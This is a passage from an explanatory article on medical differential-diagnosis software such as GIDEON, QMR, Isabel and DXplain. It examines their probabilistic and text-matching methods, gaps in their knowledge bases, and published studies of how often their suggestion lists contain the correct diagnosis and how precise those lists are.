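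Absent findings also affect the list. In the Indonesian case, the second disease listed was *Mycoplasma* infection, a bacterial infection that typically causes a cough. The patient had no cough, but the user had not entered this. Entering it would have made *Mycoplasma* less likely and chikungunya more likely. Berger attributes the length of the list to such omissions.

### What Bayes' rule needs and seldom gets

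Findings are rarely exactly independent. Suppose the clinician in country B enters both "rash" and "red spots on the skin", which mean the same thing. A program that treats them as independent multiplies by the rash frequencies twice. Dengue rises from 35% to 66% and typhoid falls from 42% to 32%, so the leading diagnosis changes without any new information. Iliad grouped related findings into clusters to guard against this.

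In real cases, the links between findings are subtler. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) gives the example of overactive parathyroid glands. They raise the level of calcium in the blood, which can cause both muscle weakness and constipation, so a patient with one is more likely to have the other. Severity has a similar effect. If a patient with cirrhosis has one sign of advanced liver damage, other signs become more likely, but a program that records cirrhosis only as present or absent does not account for this.

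The priors are often missing or wrong. Berger writes that several people in Japan had caught cholera in Thailand, which had not officially reported a case for many years. Few figures exist for Togo, so GIDEON relied on publications about neighbouring Ghana. Where nothing was available, its staff sometimes made "educated guesses". The program also treats each country as a single unit, so it lists malaria for a patient with a fever in Venezuela even if they live far from the southern region where malaria occurs. Berger expects doctors to correct most of this using their general knowledge and GIDEON's notes on each country.

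GIDEON's percentages add up to 100 whether or not the right disease is among the candidates. Its makers state that it assumes a single infectious disease explains everything the clinician enters, and they remind users that other illnesses also cause fever. If the patient has leukaemia, GIDEON will still divide the whole probability among infections. It also deliberately leaves out some infections, such as infected wounds, which a doctor should recognise without help, and human papillomavirus, which infectious disease specialists do not usually treat. The disease in first place "only carries a higher statistical probability" than the others, according to GIDEON's answers to users.

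The formula also fails when a patient has two diseases. If the traveller has both malaria and typhoid, evidence for one lowers the calculated probability of the other, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. This matters less in travel medicine than on a general ward.

Shwe and colleagues tried to remove the one-disease assumption. They converted INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, with 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links between them, into a probability model called QMR-DT, in which a patient can have any number of diseases. Their main simplifying assumption was that each disease causes a finding independently of the others. If one disease causes a fever in 50% of patients and another in 80%, a patient with both has no fever only if neither disease causes one. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so 90% of patients with both diseases have a fever. Under this assumption,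 a finding with ten possible causes needs only ten probabilities, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations of those diseases.

QMR-DT also allows for causes outside its knowledge base. Each finding has a "leak", a small probability that it occurs for such a reason, including a false-positive test. The leak is about 15% for a fast heartbeat and about 6 in 100 million for a blood culture that grows the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a rare infection. The model can therefore leave a fast heartbeat unexplained if it fits none of the listed diseases, instead of diagnosing an implausible one.

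The numbers in QMR-DT were still partly guesswork. Shwe and colleagues turned the five frequency ratings into probabilities by asking Randolph Miller for a range for each and taking the midpoints, which were 2.5, 20, 50, 80 and 98.5%. They got the leak probabilities from a line fitted to one physician's estimates for 44 findings. The priors came from about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984, but only about 60% of the disease names closely matched the hospital codes. These priors also describe people ill enough to be in hospital, so they would be a poor guide in general practice.

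### Text matching in Isabel

Isabel compares findings that the clinician types in ordinary words with texts about diseases, rather than relying on a table of ratings for every disease and finding. Isabel Healthcare's press release *Isabel Differential Diagnosis Tool Achieves 98% Accuracy in New Study* describes two stages. A "Pattern Recognition Engine" matches the clinician's text with thousands of selected documents on how diseases can present, and then further algorithms, which the company has tuned over many years, process the results. According to a company brochure, the program shows only conditions relevant to the patient's age, gender and region.

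The engine is proprietary, but the general technique is familiar from search engines. In a simple version, a word counts for more if few documents contain it. Suppose the traveller from Thailand also has jaundice and sore calves, and the clinician types "fever, jaundice, calf pain". Hundreds of disease descriptions mention fever, so that word hardly affects the order. Few mention calf pain, so that term counts for more. A description of leptospirosis contains all three terms and rises to the top, although nobody has rated how strongly calf pain points to leptospirosis.

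Text matching avoids the problem of unknown frequencies by not using frequencies. A simple matcher counts how many descriptions mention a finding, not how many patients have it, so a text that mentions jaundice as a rare complication may match as well as one about a disease that nearly always causes it. The technique also has no natural way to include priors, so a rare disease can outrank a common one if its description happens to use the right words. Filters for age and region remove some implausible diseases but do not estimate how likely the rest are.

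Correlated findings remain a problem, since "yellow skin" and "yellow eyes" can each add to the match. Synonyms and negatives are also a problem, because a program that only matches words would miss that "short of breath" and "dyspnoea" mean the same thing, and would count "no fever" as fever. Isabel is meant to do better. Joseph Britto, its co-founder, told AHRQ WebM&M, a US government publication on patient safety, that Isabel's essential innovation was natural language processing, software that uses statistical inference to "make sense" of documents.

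If a patient has two diseases, each disease's description will match only part of what the clinician typed. Both may still appear on the list, which is enough if the list only serves as a reminder. But a third disease with a long description that includes some findings from each could rank above them, much as diseases of many organs did in INTERNIST-1.

Isabel Healthcare now describes all this as machine learning. As of 2026, its home page says the company has used machine learning since it was founded in 1999. Its *Isabel DDx Companion* says the system was trained over 22 years with evidence-based knowledge and feedback from practising clinicians. Its *Isabel DDx FAQs* still uses the older terms, describing pattern recognition software that works on a database of disease presentations.

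These may well be different names for the same technology. Software that learns from text which words belong together is machine learning in a broad sense, so the label is defensible. But "training" could also mean that editors chose better documents and adjusted the results when doctors complained. Many readers would now take the label to mean that Isabel learns from patients' outcomes, which the company's wording does not establish.

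### The size of a knowledge base and the work of maintaining it

None of the three methods can diagnose a disease that is missing from its knowledge base, and it is hard to say how many diseases a knowledge base should include. In 1989, Iliad's developers asked experts, librarians and professional bodies for a complete list of the diseases of internal medicine, and concluded that none existed (Bouhaddou, Lepage and colleagues, *An Approach to Evaluating the Completeness of a Medical Knowledge Base*). They compiled their own list of 1,482 diseases from textbooks, disease classifications and the lists of other programs. QMR's developers thought that about 750 would cover the field.

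Much of that gap depends on what counts as one disease. Bouhaddou and colleagues, for instance, chose to treat angina as a symptom of narrowed heart arteries rather than as a disease. Comparing systems by size is therefore risky. According to Isabel's material, it covers over 10,000 conditions, nearly four times DXplain's 2,680 or so, but its FAQ describes these as "disease and causative drug presentations", so a drug that causes a rash may be an entry of its own.

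Gaps in the knowledge base matter more when patients have several diseases. Miller and colleagues estimated that INTERNIST-1 covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75%, the chance that it covered all three diagnoses of a patient with three was 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. When they looked for test cases, only 19 of the 42 they reviewed had all their major diagnoses in the knowledge base.

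A disease can also be in the knowledge base but have a faulty profile. DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses in the study by Feldman and colleagues, but its profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of abnormal proteins in the blood, lacked one of the proteins found in the disease. In a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, DXplain gave too much weight to the three-week duration of the chest pain, which pushed the correct diagnosis down the list. As Myers explains, INTERNIST-1 can only treat a finding missing from a disease's profile as one that does not occur in the disease, so the finding counts against that diagnosis.

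Adding a new test to a system of this kind is therefore a lot of work. Somebody has to decide which existing diseases can produce an abnormal result, and any disease they overlook will lose points whenever a patient has that result. Adding a disease is also laborious. When DXplain had about 2,400 diseases, the average profile contained 53 findings, according to Massachusetts General Hospital. Each finding needs two numbers, so an average profile required more than 100 judgements.

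GIDEON has to keep up with outbreaks around the world. GIDEON's *The differential diagnosis tool for infectious diseases* reports that the system covers more than 370 diseases and 240 countries and regions, or nearly 90,000 combinations of disease and place. A dengue outbreak can change a country's figure for the disease within weeks. The company says that infectious disease specialists update the system daily.

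Text matching should need the least work per disease, because an editor can add a good description without rating each finding in it. The quality of the list depends on which texts the editor picks, and errors are harder to trace than those caused by a wrong number in a profile.

One comparison suggests that the contents of a knowledge base matter at least as much as the formula. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* tested a prototype called Doknosis, which uses set covering, a fairly simple method that looks for diseases that account for as many of the findings as possible. Over 117 test cases, Doknosis did about as well as DXplain. It did better on tropical and other infectious diseases, where its knowledge base was strong, and worse on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

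## How often is the correct diagnosis on the list?

In most published tests, a general diagnostic system lists the correct diagnosis in between half and nine-tenths of cases. The rate can vary as much for a single program. In one study, Isabel listed the correct diagnosis in 30% of one set of cases and 74% of another. Much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the cases, who entered the findings and what counted as correct, so a rate means little without these details.

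### INTERNIST-1 against the hospital's doctors

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 in 1982 on case conferences that Massachusetts General Hospital had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences a doctor, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the answer. The team chose conferences from 1969, a year it had never used in developing the program, and entered only the findings available to the discussant. The 19 cases that the knowledge base covered had 43 major diagnoses in total.

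The scoring was stricter than in most later tests. INTERNIST-1 got credit only if it settled on the correct diagnosis or, when it could not settle on one, ranked the correct one first. The same rule applied to the discussants and the hospital's own clinicians.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
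| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses offered | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. The program offered slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than the doctors. The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed.

The 58% probably overstates how well the program would have done in practice. Dropping 23 of the first 42 cases was a fair way to test the scoring method, but a doctor using the program in 1982 would not have known which patients to drop. Nobody checked beforehand whether the doctors in the study had heard of each disease, so they had no cases dropped for that reason.

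### Four programs on 105 hard cases

The 1994 comparison of DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR included diseases missing from some of the programs' knowledge bases. Expert clinicians wrote the 105 case summaries based on real patients, and testers entered each one using the vocabulary that the program's developer provided.

The four programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases. On average, 19 to 37% of the diagnoses they listed were relevant, and they named fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. They partly made up for this by suggesting about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had missed. No program was best on every measure. The rate of correct diagnoses also depended heavily on how many of the listed diagnoses were counted. QMR had the correct diagnosis in its top five in only 35% of cases.

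Some analyses of this comparison use only the 63 of 105 cases whose correct diagnosis was in all four knowledge bases. In the other 42, at least one program could not have listed the correct diagnosis. The 63 cases are better for comparing how well the programs handle diseases they cover, while the full set is a better guide to how useful a program would be to a clinician. Riches and colleagues count 63 cases in their review and give relevance figures of 21 to 46%, presumably higher than the original 19 to 37% because the other 42 cases are excluded.

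Jerome Kassirer, then the journal's editor, gave computer-assisted diagnosis a C in the same issue. That seems about right. Listing the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases is respectable, since the cases were deliberately hard. But a doctor could not have told from the screen which lists were missing it.

### Hospital patients and newer programs

Hammersley and Cooney (1988), in *Evaluating the utility of available differential diagnosis systems*, tested Meditel and DXplain on 103 consecutive cases from the internal medicine service at the University of Michigan. They used consecutive cases rather than cases that experts pick for their difficulty, which may not resemble the patients on a ward. They entered the history, examination and laboratory results from admission and compared each program's lists with the discharge diagnoses. According to Riches and colleagues, the correct diagnosis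 ranked ninth on average for one program and between tenth and eleventh for the other.

A test of QMR at a teaching hospital in Calgary came closer to the situation in which a doctor might want help. Researchers went through 1,144 consecutive admissions and found 154 patients who had come in with a recent, undiagnosed illness and later received a definite diagnosis. Two physicians who were familiar with QMR, but not experts in it, separately entered findings from the charts without knowing the final diagnosis. The researchers counted a case as a success if the correct diagnosis was in the top five, because they considered five a practical number to investigate.

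One physician succeeded in 62 of the 154 cases (40%) and the other in 56 (36%). The correct diagnosis came first in 23% of cases and was somewhere on the list in 65%. Gaps in QMR's knowledge base explain only a small part of the failures. It contained the correct diagnosis in 137 cases, and counting only those raises the physicians' success rates to 45% and 41%.

Two of the Calgary patients show what QMR did well and badly. A 75-year-old man had a mass in his chest wall, a cough, a fever and shadows on his chest X-ray. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis first, even though it was a rare bacterial infection called thoracic actinomycosis. A 42-year-old woman had ten days of nausea, muscle pain, fever, headache and lower abdominal pain. She had an abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube, which is far more common, but QMR ranked it 156th because her findings fitted too many other diseases.

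By 2011, newer products had replaced Iliad, Meditel and QMR. *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) identified 23 programs and tested the four that met its criteria: DXplain, Isabel, Diagnosis Pro and PEPID. Medical students entered the findings from 20 cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a self-assessment course for physicians. Each list received a score from one to five, with five for the exact diagnosis.

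DXplain and Isabel tied with an average score of 3.45, ahead of Diagnosis Pro with 2.65 and PEPID with 1.70. One of the two leaders listed the exact diagnosis in nine of the 20 cases and the other in ten. The study had no outside funding, so it has fewer potential conflicts of interest than most in this field, but it was very small. Ten successes in 20 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The result is a reason to prefer DXplain or Isabel to PEPID, but it doesn't show which of the two is better.

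### Isabel's own studies and the independent ones

Isabel Healthcare says on its web page about accuracy, *DDx Generator*, that studies generally show Isabel lists the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases from the initial findings alone. One cited study used 563 cases of diagnostic error, covering 300 diagnoses, from case reports, journals and detailed press articles. In a press release, the company claims 98% in a new study.

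People close to Isabel produced much of the early evidence about it. Padmanabhan Ramnarayan is the first author of five of the ten tests of Isabel that Riches and colleagues list. The largest of those five with real patients took place in British emergency departments and was published in 2007. Isabel listed the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases and ranked it in the top ten in 78%. Joseph Britto, Isabel's co-founder, co-wrote the paper.

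The Swiss group that later ran the DDX-BRO trial first checked whether the German version worked. *Is language an issue?* (Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues, 2023) used 50 cases from an emergency medicine textbook and 50 real patients from the emergency department of Bern's university hospital. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the study. Isabel Healthcare provided access to the program and had also supported a congress that one author chaired.

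Isabel listed the correct diagnosis in 82% of the 100 cases (95% confidence interval 73 to 88%). The correct diagnosis was in the top 20 in 71% of cases, the top ten in 61% and the top three in 37%. Isabel listed it for 88% of the textbook cases and 76% of the real patients, a difference that could be due to chance, but it ranked significantly higher on the lists for the textbook cases.

The selection of patients probably raised Isabel's success rate. Marcin and colleagues excluded trauma, resuscitation and psychiatric emergencies from the textbook cases because they saw little need for a diagnosis program in such cases. They included real patients in the main test only if the emergency department's diagnosis still held at discharge. This was meant to ensure that the findings at arrival were enough to make the diagnosis, but it also limited the test to patients whom doctors had already diagnosed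 correctly.

They therefore ran a second, smaller test on 19 patients whose diagnosis had changed between the emergency department and discharge. Isabel listed the discharge diagnosis for nine of them (47%) and ranked it in the top five for four. One of the nine had left the emergency department with a diagnosis of acute bronchitis but turned out to have a clot in the lung. Another had been diagnosed with gastritis but had pneumonia.

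This result is the most relevant one for a program meant to prevent errors, and it is well below the 82% in the main test. With only 19 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 68%. The emergency doctors had not listed the final diagnosis as a possibility for any of these patients, so a program that lists it in half of such cases might still be useful.

Fritz and colleagues compared Isabel with Memem7, a non-commercial program that ranks diseases using a large network of medical terms. One of the team chose the search terms for every case. For Isabel, only the first ten suggestions counted. The results depended heavily on where the cases came from:

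| Cases with an agreed diagnosis | Isabel | Memem7 |
|---|---|---|
| 74 from a telepathology network in Afghanistan | 30% | 54% |
| 46 from a German online forum for doctors | 74% | 33% |
| 50 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 68% | 56% |
| All 170 | 53% | 49% |

Isabel seems to have scored low on the Afghan cases because its vocabulary was a poor match for the pathologists' descriptions of tissue and cells that filled them. Memem7 had been developed around that kind of language. The cases were mostly everyday ones, so difficulty does not explain Isabel's score. Both programs found the correct diagnosis in only 46 of the 170 cases, but at least one of them found it in 127, or 75%. Two non-specialist doctors on the team also attempted the 50 journal cases and got 28% of them right.

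Two members of the team had developed Memem7, and one of them had also helped decide the correct diagnoses for the Afghan cases, on which Memem7 did better than Isabel. That is a reason for some caution about the result, though the team reported Memem7's poor performance on the forum cases just as plainly.

*Cracking the code* (2025) compared Isabel with specialists from several fields who met to discuss patients with suspected rare diseases. Isabel's suggestions often differed from theirs. The study concluded that Isabel can help when clinicians filter its input, but may not yet be fully effective on its own.

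### The thin evidence on GIDEON

Berger, who designed GIDEON, and a colleague named Blackman tested the program on 495 cases. The correct disease was on the list in 94.7% of cases and ranked first in 75%.

Ross and Shapiro (1998), in *Evaluation of the computer program GIDEON (Global Infectious Disease and Epidemiology Network)*, found a lower figure among patients with fever on a medical service in Boston. GIDEON listed the correct diagnosis in 69% of these patients and ranked it first in 60%. The correct diagnosis was usually first when it was listed, so the main problem was that GIDEON often left it out.

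That pattern fits GIDEON's built-in assumption of a single infection, since many hospital patients with a fever do not have one simple infection. Luo and Bartlett (2006), in *Use of the Computer Program GIDEON at an Inpatient Infectious Diseases Consultation*, make this point about their own hospital, where many of the problems that reached the infectious disease specialists also involved complications of surgery, effects of medication or injection drug use. They concluded that such programs appeared to be best used outside a major hospital's infectious diseases team.

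GIDEON should be better suited to travellers. In 2008, a Belgian team published a test of it on 161 patients with a fever after a stay in the tropics, picked at random from a group of 1,842. One investigator entered the findings. GIDEON placed the correct diagnosis in its top five for 64% of the 129 patients with an established infection. Its accuracy tended to fall when the investigator entered more than three findings. In 11 patients with severe conditions, GIDEON ruled out the correct diagnosis because the investigator had entered characteristics unrelated to the disease.

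The Belgian team described GIDEON's performance as "relatively good and reproducible" but impaired by conceptual weaknesses, and warned that the program might be hazardous for inexperienced physicians. GIDEON's website quotes only the favourable part.

The largest test by far came from the Polish military. *Czułość i specyficzność komputerowych systemów medycznej diagnostyki różnicowej na przykładzie programu GEDEON* (Dąbrowiecki and Kierznikowicz, 2002) used about 3,000 records of soldiers on peacekeeping missions in Egypt, Lebanon and Cambodia. Doctors on a training course filled in forms from the records, with the final diagnosis removed, and entered them into GIDEON. The program listed the correct disease in only 25% of cases, because many of the notes were too brief. When a second group of doctors worked from records with full histories, the program listed the correct disease in 83%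 of cases and ranked it first in about 70%.

The 83% is hard to interpret. At one point in the second phase, the organisers asked doctors to fill in the forms using their knowledge of a specific disease, which is very different from diagnosing an unknown one. The soldiers' illnesses were also mostly ordinary, with upper respiratory infections and intestinal worms making up 85% of them and malaria 1.6%. Dąbrowiecki and Kierznikowicz use "specificity" for the share of cases with the correct disease in first place, which is very different from the word's meaning in test statistics.

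This is little evidence for a program that has been on sale since the 1990s. The reports by Ross and Shapiro and by Luo and Bartlett are each two pages long. In answer to a question about its accuracy, GIDEON lists six published studies, none more recent than 2008. The company has since added diseases and outbreak data, so nobody outside it can say with much confidence how accurate the current version is.

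### The pooled rate of 70%

Riches and colleagues combined 38 sets of results from 28 studies and arrived at a retrieval rate of 70% (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%). They also calculated a rate for each program with enough data:

| Program | Pooled retrieval rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 89% | 83 to 94% |
| Meditel | 81% | 74 to 88% |
| DXplain | 68% | 57 to 79% |
| QMR | 64% | 55 to 73% |
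| Iliad | 62% | 38 to 86% |

The individual results ran from 25%, for PEPID in the study by Bond and colleagues, to 98% for a Spanish program in a very small test. Eleven were below 60% and 13 above 80%. The review's measure of heterogeneity, I², was 97%, so almost all of this variation reflects real differences between the tests rather than chance. The 70% is therefore an average of very different results. Its confidence interval measures the precision of that average and is a poor guide to what the next hospital to try a program would find.

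The table does not reliably show which program is best, because the programs were tested on different cases. Isabel's pooled figure is 21 points higher than DXplain's, but the two tied when Bond and colleagues tested them on the same 20 cases. DXplain's figure comes from only four sets of results and Isabel's from seven.

For programs still on sale at the time, the pooled rate was 74%. The 81% given in the review's discussion covers only the two most common of these programs. The difference comes mainly from PEPID and Diagnosis Pro, which did badly in the one study that tested them.

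Seven of the studies also compared a program with doctors or students on the same cases. The programs did slightly better on average, by 0.12 of a standard deviation, but the confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 0.53, so they could be somewhat worse than the doctors and students or moderately better. The reviewers found that retrieval rates were lower for complex cases than for easy ones, and lower still when a patient had several diagnoses.

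Many of the studies were weak. Riches and colleagues scored each one on a standard checklist for diagnostic research and found the most serious problems in how researchers had selected the cases. Only three studies had a low risk of bias on seven or more criteria. Leaving out the worst studies lowered the pooled rate only slightly, to 68%. This is only mildly reassuring, since most of the remaining studies also relied on old cases.

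The reviewers added an item about commercial funding to the checklist because the makers of the software had paid for some of the studies. They consider this likely to bias the results and recommend that future studies get their funding elsewhere. Often they could not tell whether the people who entered the data worked for the company. Their statistical test for publication bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). They also calculate that it would take 1,056 further studies to overturn the result, but this calculation is designed for treatments, where "no effect" has an obvious meaning, and is of little use for a retrieval rate.

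### Why the rates differ so much

The amount of information entered probably matters most. In a test of QMR on 27 published case conferences, the user entered everything that was eventually known, including the results of routine tests, and the correct diagnosis was in the top five in 93% of cases. In Calgary, where QMR was given only the information available at referral, the correct diagnosis was in the top five in 36 to 40% of cases. The cases differed too, so information may not explain the whole gap. But doctors want suggestions early, before test results have settled the question, and the lower figure is closer to what they would get then.

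A system can also seem more accurate than it is when the person choosing the key symptoms knows the diagnosis, as the investigators did in the German test of Isabel. That person may unintentionally keep the findings that point to the disease and drop the distracting ones. Published cases carry the same risk, because whoever wrote them up knew the diagnosis.

Two people can get different lists for the same patient. Marcin and colleagues had two investigators separately prepare the same 20 cases. Isabel found the correct diagnosis in 16 cases for one investigator and 17 for the other, but these were not always the same cases, and the kappa for agreement was only 0.32. Translating the search terms into English and using the English version left the accuracy about the same but changed roughly a quarter of the suggestions on each list.

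Some of this disagreement arises because Isabel's users type findings as free text. If Isabel does not recognise a phrase, it first removes small words, including "no", and then tries shorter and shorter pieces of what remains. GIDEON's users choose findings from a fixed list instead, and in the Belgian test they agreed much more closely on whether the program had succeeded (kappa 0.83).

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. Marcin and colleagues accepted "leukemia" for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and "brain tumors" for cancer that had spread to the brain from elsewhere. This is reasonable, because either suggestion would probably send a doctor in the right direction, but a study that required the exact disease would have scored both as failures. Vague final diagnoses can count unfairly against a program, as when it is marked wrong for not suggesting "lower back pain"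 to a user who entered lower back pain as a symptom. Ten of the 100 patients had a final diagnosis such as this or an unspecified infection, and Isabel missed six of them, compared with 12 of the 90 who had a specific disease.

Different cut-offs explain some of the remaining variation, but rates still differ considerably when the cut-off is the same. Isabel listed the correct diagnosis in its top ten for 78% of cases in the British emergency departments, 61% in the Swiss test and 53% across the three sets used by Fritz and colleagues. Isabel's co-founder was an author of the British study, which may have biased its result upwards. Marcin and colleagues suggest that the British rate was higher because the researchers collected their data prospectively and under stricter control, while Marcin's team had to rely on what the emergency doctors had written down. Both explanations could be true,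 and no study has compared a team from the company with an independent one on the same patients.

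## How specific are the lists?

In most tests, general diagnostic systems listed between 13 and 49 diseases per patient on average, and usually no more than one was correct. Such lists still have a specificity above 98% by the ordinary definition, but that figure is almost no help in judging how useful a list is.

### Why ordinary specificity flatters these programs

Suppose a program's knowledge base holds 2,680 diseases, about as many as DXplain's, and the program lists 40 of them for a patient who has exactly one, which is on the list. Of the 2,679 diseases the patient does not have, the program wrongly lists 39 and correctly leaves out 2,640, so its specificity is 2,640 ÷ 2,679, or 98.5%. But its precision, the share of its suggestions that are right, is only 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

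| Diseases in the knowledge base | Diseases listed | Correct one on the list? | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,680 | 40 | Yes | 98.5% | 2.5% |
| 2,680 | 40 | No | 98.5% | 0% |
| 2,680 | 10 | Yes | 99.7% | 10% |
| 2,680 | 10 | No | 99.6% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 40 | Yes | 99.6% | 2.5% |

A list that misses the patient's disease has practically the same specificity as one that includes it, and an empty list would have a specificity of 100%. A company could also raise its program's specificity by adding thousands of diseases that the program never suggests. Cutting the list from 40 diagnoses to ten quadruples its precision, but only if the correct diagnosis stays on the list.

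Few researchers have calculated ordinary specificity for a general system. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* (Rodríguez-González, Torres-Niño and colleagues, 2012) reports a specificity near 95% for ML-DDSS on 20 written cases. The five physicians who worked on the same cases scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. ML-DDSS covered only 24 diseases, so each wrong suggestion lowered its specificity for a case by about four percentage points, and 95% corresponds to roughly one wrong suggestion per case. With DXplain's larger knowledge base, the same error rate would give a specificity of 99.96%.

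*Cracking the code* reports a study of Isabel using 100 real patients at a centre for rare diseases in Bonn. Isabel's knowledge base then held 5,946 diseases, plus 3,606 drugs that might cause symptoms. It made 4,016 suggestions for the 100 patients. The researchers compared the top ten for each patient, 1,000 suggestions in total, with what the specialists had proposed at their case conferences. Forty matched, and 66 patients had no match. If the specialists were right, Isabel's top ten had a specificity of about 99.8% and a precision of 4%.

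That 4% understates how well Isabel performed. The specialists made only 382 proposals, including recommendations for further procedures, so even perfect agreement would have left most of the 1,000 suggestions unmatched. Nobody followed the patients to confirm their diagnoses. Isabel also received the patients' information unfiltered, whereas a doctor would normally pick out the important findings first.

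Precision is a strict measure, because a differential diagnosis is supposed to contain alternatives. Asking experts which suggestions are reasonable is more lenient, but even by that standard, only 19 to 37% of suggestions were relevant in the 1994 comparison, *Performance of 4 Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*.

### How long the lists are, and where the correct diagnosis comes

Riches and colleagues collected the first five averages in this table. The last two come from the test of the German version of Isabel and from Bonn.

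| Program | Study published | Average number of suggestions | Precision if the correct diagnosis is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditel | 1975 | 40.6 | 2.5% |
| Meditel | 1988 | 46.5 | 2.2% |
| QMR | 1998 | 48.5 | 2.1% |
| Isabel | 2003 | 13 | 7.7% |
| Isabel | 2009 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Isabel | 2023 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Isabel | 2025 | 40 | 2.5% |

In 2016, Riches and colleagues could fairly note that Isabel's lists were shorter than those of the older programs, but most of that advantage is gone in the later figures. A higher display limit may explain some of the change. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that Isabel showed at most 30 suggestions in 2006, so an average of 30 suggests that most lists reached the limit. The limit was 100 when Fritz and colleagues used it.

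The correct diagnosis is seldom first on the list. Riches and colleagues found two studies that reported how often it came first, 28% of cases for RECONSIDER and 23% for QMR. It was in the top ten in 78% of cases for Isabel and 68% for RECONSIDER. A test of QMR and Iliad on emergency patients produced the two lowest top-ten figures, 51% and 44%. The correct diagnosis had an average rank between 2.3, for Iliad in one small study, and 10.7. A doctor who reads only the first ten suggestions will therefore miss many diagnoses that the program found.

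### What a shorter list costs

In the German Isabel test, Marcin and colleagues reported success at several cut-offs for the same 100 cases, so readers can calculate how many successes each extension of the list adds.

| Suggestions read per patient | Correct diagnoses found in 100 cases | Wrong suggestions read for each one found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 7 |
| 10 | 61 | 15 |
| 20 | 71 | 27 |
| All (38 on average) | 82 | 45 |

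Correct diagnoses quickly become rarer further down the list. A clinician who reads from the fourth suggestion to the tenth finds one more correct diagnosis for every 29 suggestions. From the 11th to the 20th, finding one takes 100 suggestions, and after the 20th it takes about 160. But reading on never becomes useless, since 21 of the 82 diagnoses that Isabel found were below tenth place. Where to stop depends on how bad it is to miss a diagnosis and how much trouble the extra suggestions cause.

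Riches and colleagues call the length of the list "a key predictor" of whether it contains the correct diagnosis. Reading further down any one list does make finding the correct diagnosis more likely, but Berner and colleagues found that cases with longer lists were not more likely to have the correct diagnosis on them. They also found that how a list's length related to its relevance differed between programs, so a shorter list is not reliably more relevant.

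Vague findings make lists longer. Rodríguez-González and colleagues explain that a program built for high sensitivity returns every disease that matches, however improbable. This is a problem because doctors have the most reason to ask for help when they have only vague findings.

### What wrong suggestions do to doctors

Doctors can overlook or dismiss the correct diagnosis even when it is on the list. In *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, junior doctors at four English hospitals recorded their plans for real children before and after seeing Isabel's suggestions. In 13 of 104 cases, they added an important diagnosis they had missed. In another five, they ignored the missing diagnosis although Isabel listed it, so they passed over more than a quarter of the listed diagnoses they needed. The trial version showed only ten suggestions. They would probably have missed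 more on a list of 40, though nobody has tested this directly.

Wrong suggestions can also lead a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis. Riches and colleagues report a study in which doctors removed the correct diagnosis from their own list after consulting the program in 6.3% of cases with Iliad and 5.8% with QMR. Some of these doctors might have changed their minds anyway.

More often the doctor's own list grows, as it did in six of the nine studies in the review that looked at this. Doctors in the paediatric study went from an average of 2.2 diagnoses to 3.2. Riches and colleagues worry that long lists make doctors less certain, which is plausible, but they offer no measurement of it. In a qualitative study summarised on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, some emergency physicians thought suggested diagnoses could reduce bias and others thought they could introduce it.

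In the DDX-BRO trial, any added uncertainty had mostly gone by the time patients left the emergency department. Hautz and colleagues report that doctors recorded a single diagnosis, with no alternatives, for 79% of patients in the Isabel periods and 78% in the other periods.

Extra tests are the most obvious way for a false lead to cost money or hurt someone. The DDX-BRO team raised this concern before their trial. Their registration entry, as reproduced by MedPath, calls most available systems "overcautious" and likely to increase the use of diagnostic resources. The evidence in the 2016 review is mixed:

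- In a study of Isabel with simulated cases, users added at least one significant test in 9.3% of cases.
- Another part of the same research found that the average number of tests tended to rise.
- A trial of QMR with junior doctors found no improvement in the quality of the tests they chose.
- The 1975 study of Meditel found that doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests.

These results are hard to combine because they measure different things. A "significant" test is one that the patient probably needed, so an increase in those is a benefit. In the paediatric study, the average number of tests rose only from 2.7 to 2.9 per child, and the expert panel judged none of the added tests or treatments harmful. The later Swiss trial found no clear difference in testing. So far, then, there is little evidence that long lists lead to many more investigations, at least among hospital doctors who have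 seniors to consult.

### The case for a broad list

Defenders of these programs reply that precision is the wrong standard for a reminder, because doctors don't need a program to name a disease they already have in mind. The protocol for the DDX-BRO trial, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, cites research in which misdiagnosis was most common when doctors had never considered the correct diagnosis and so explained away the evidence that did not fit. A list of only the three most likely diseases would mostly repeat what such doctors had already considered.

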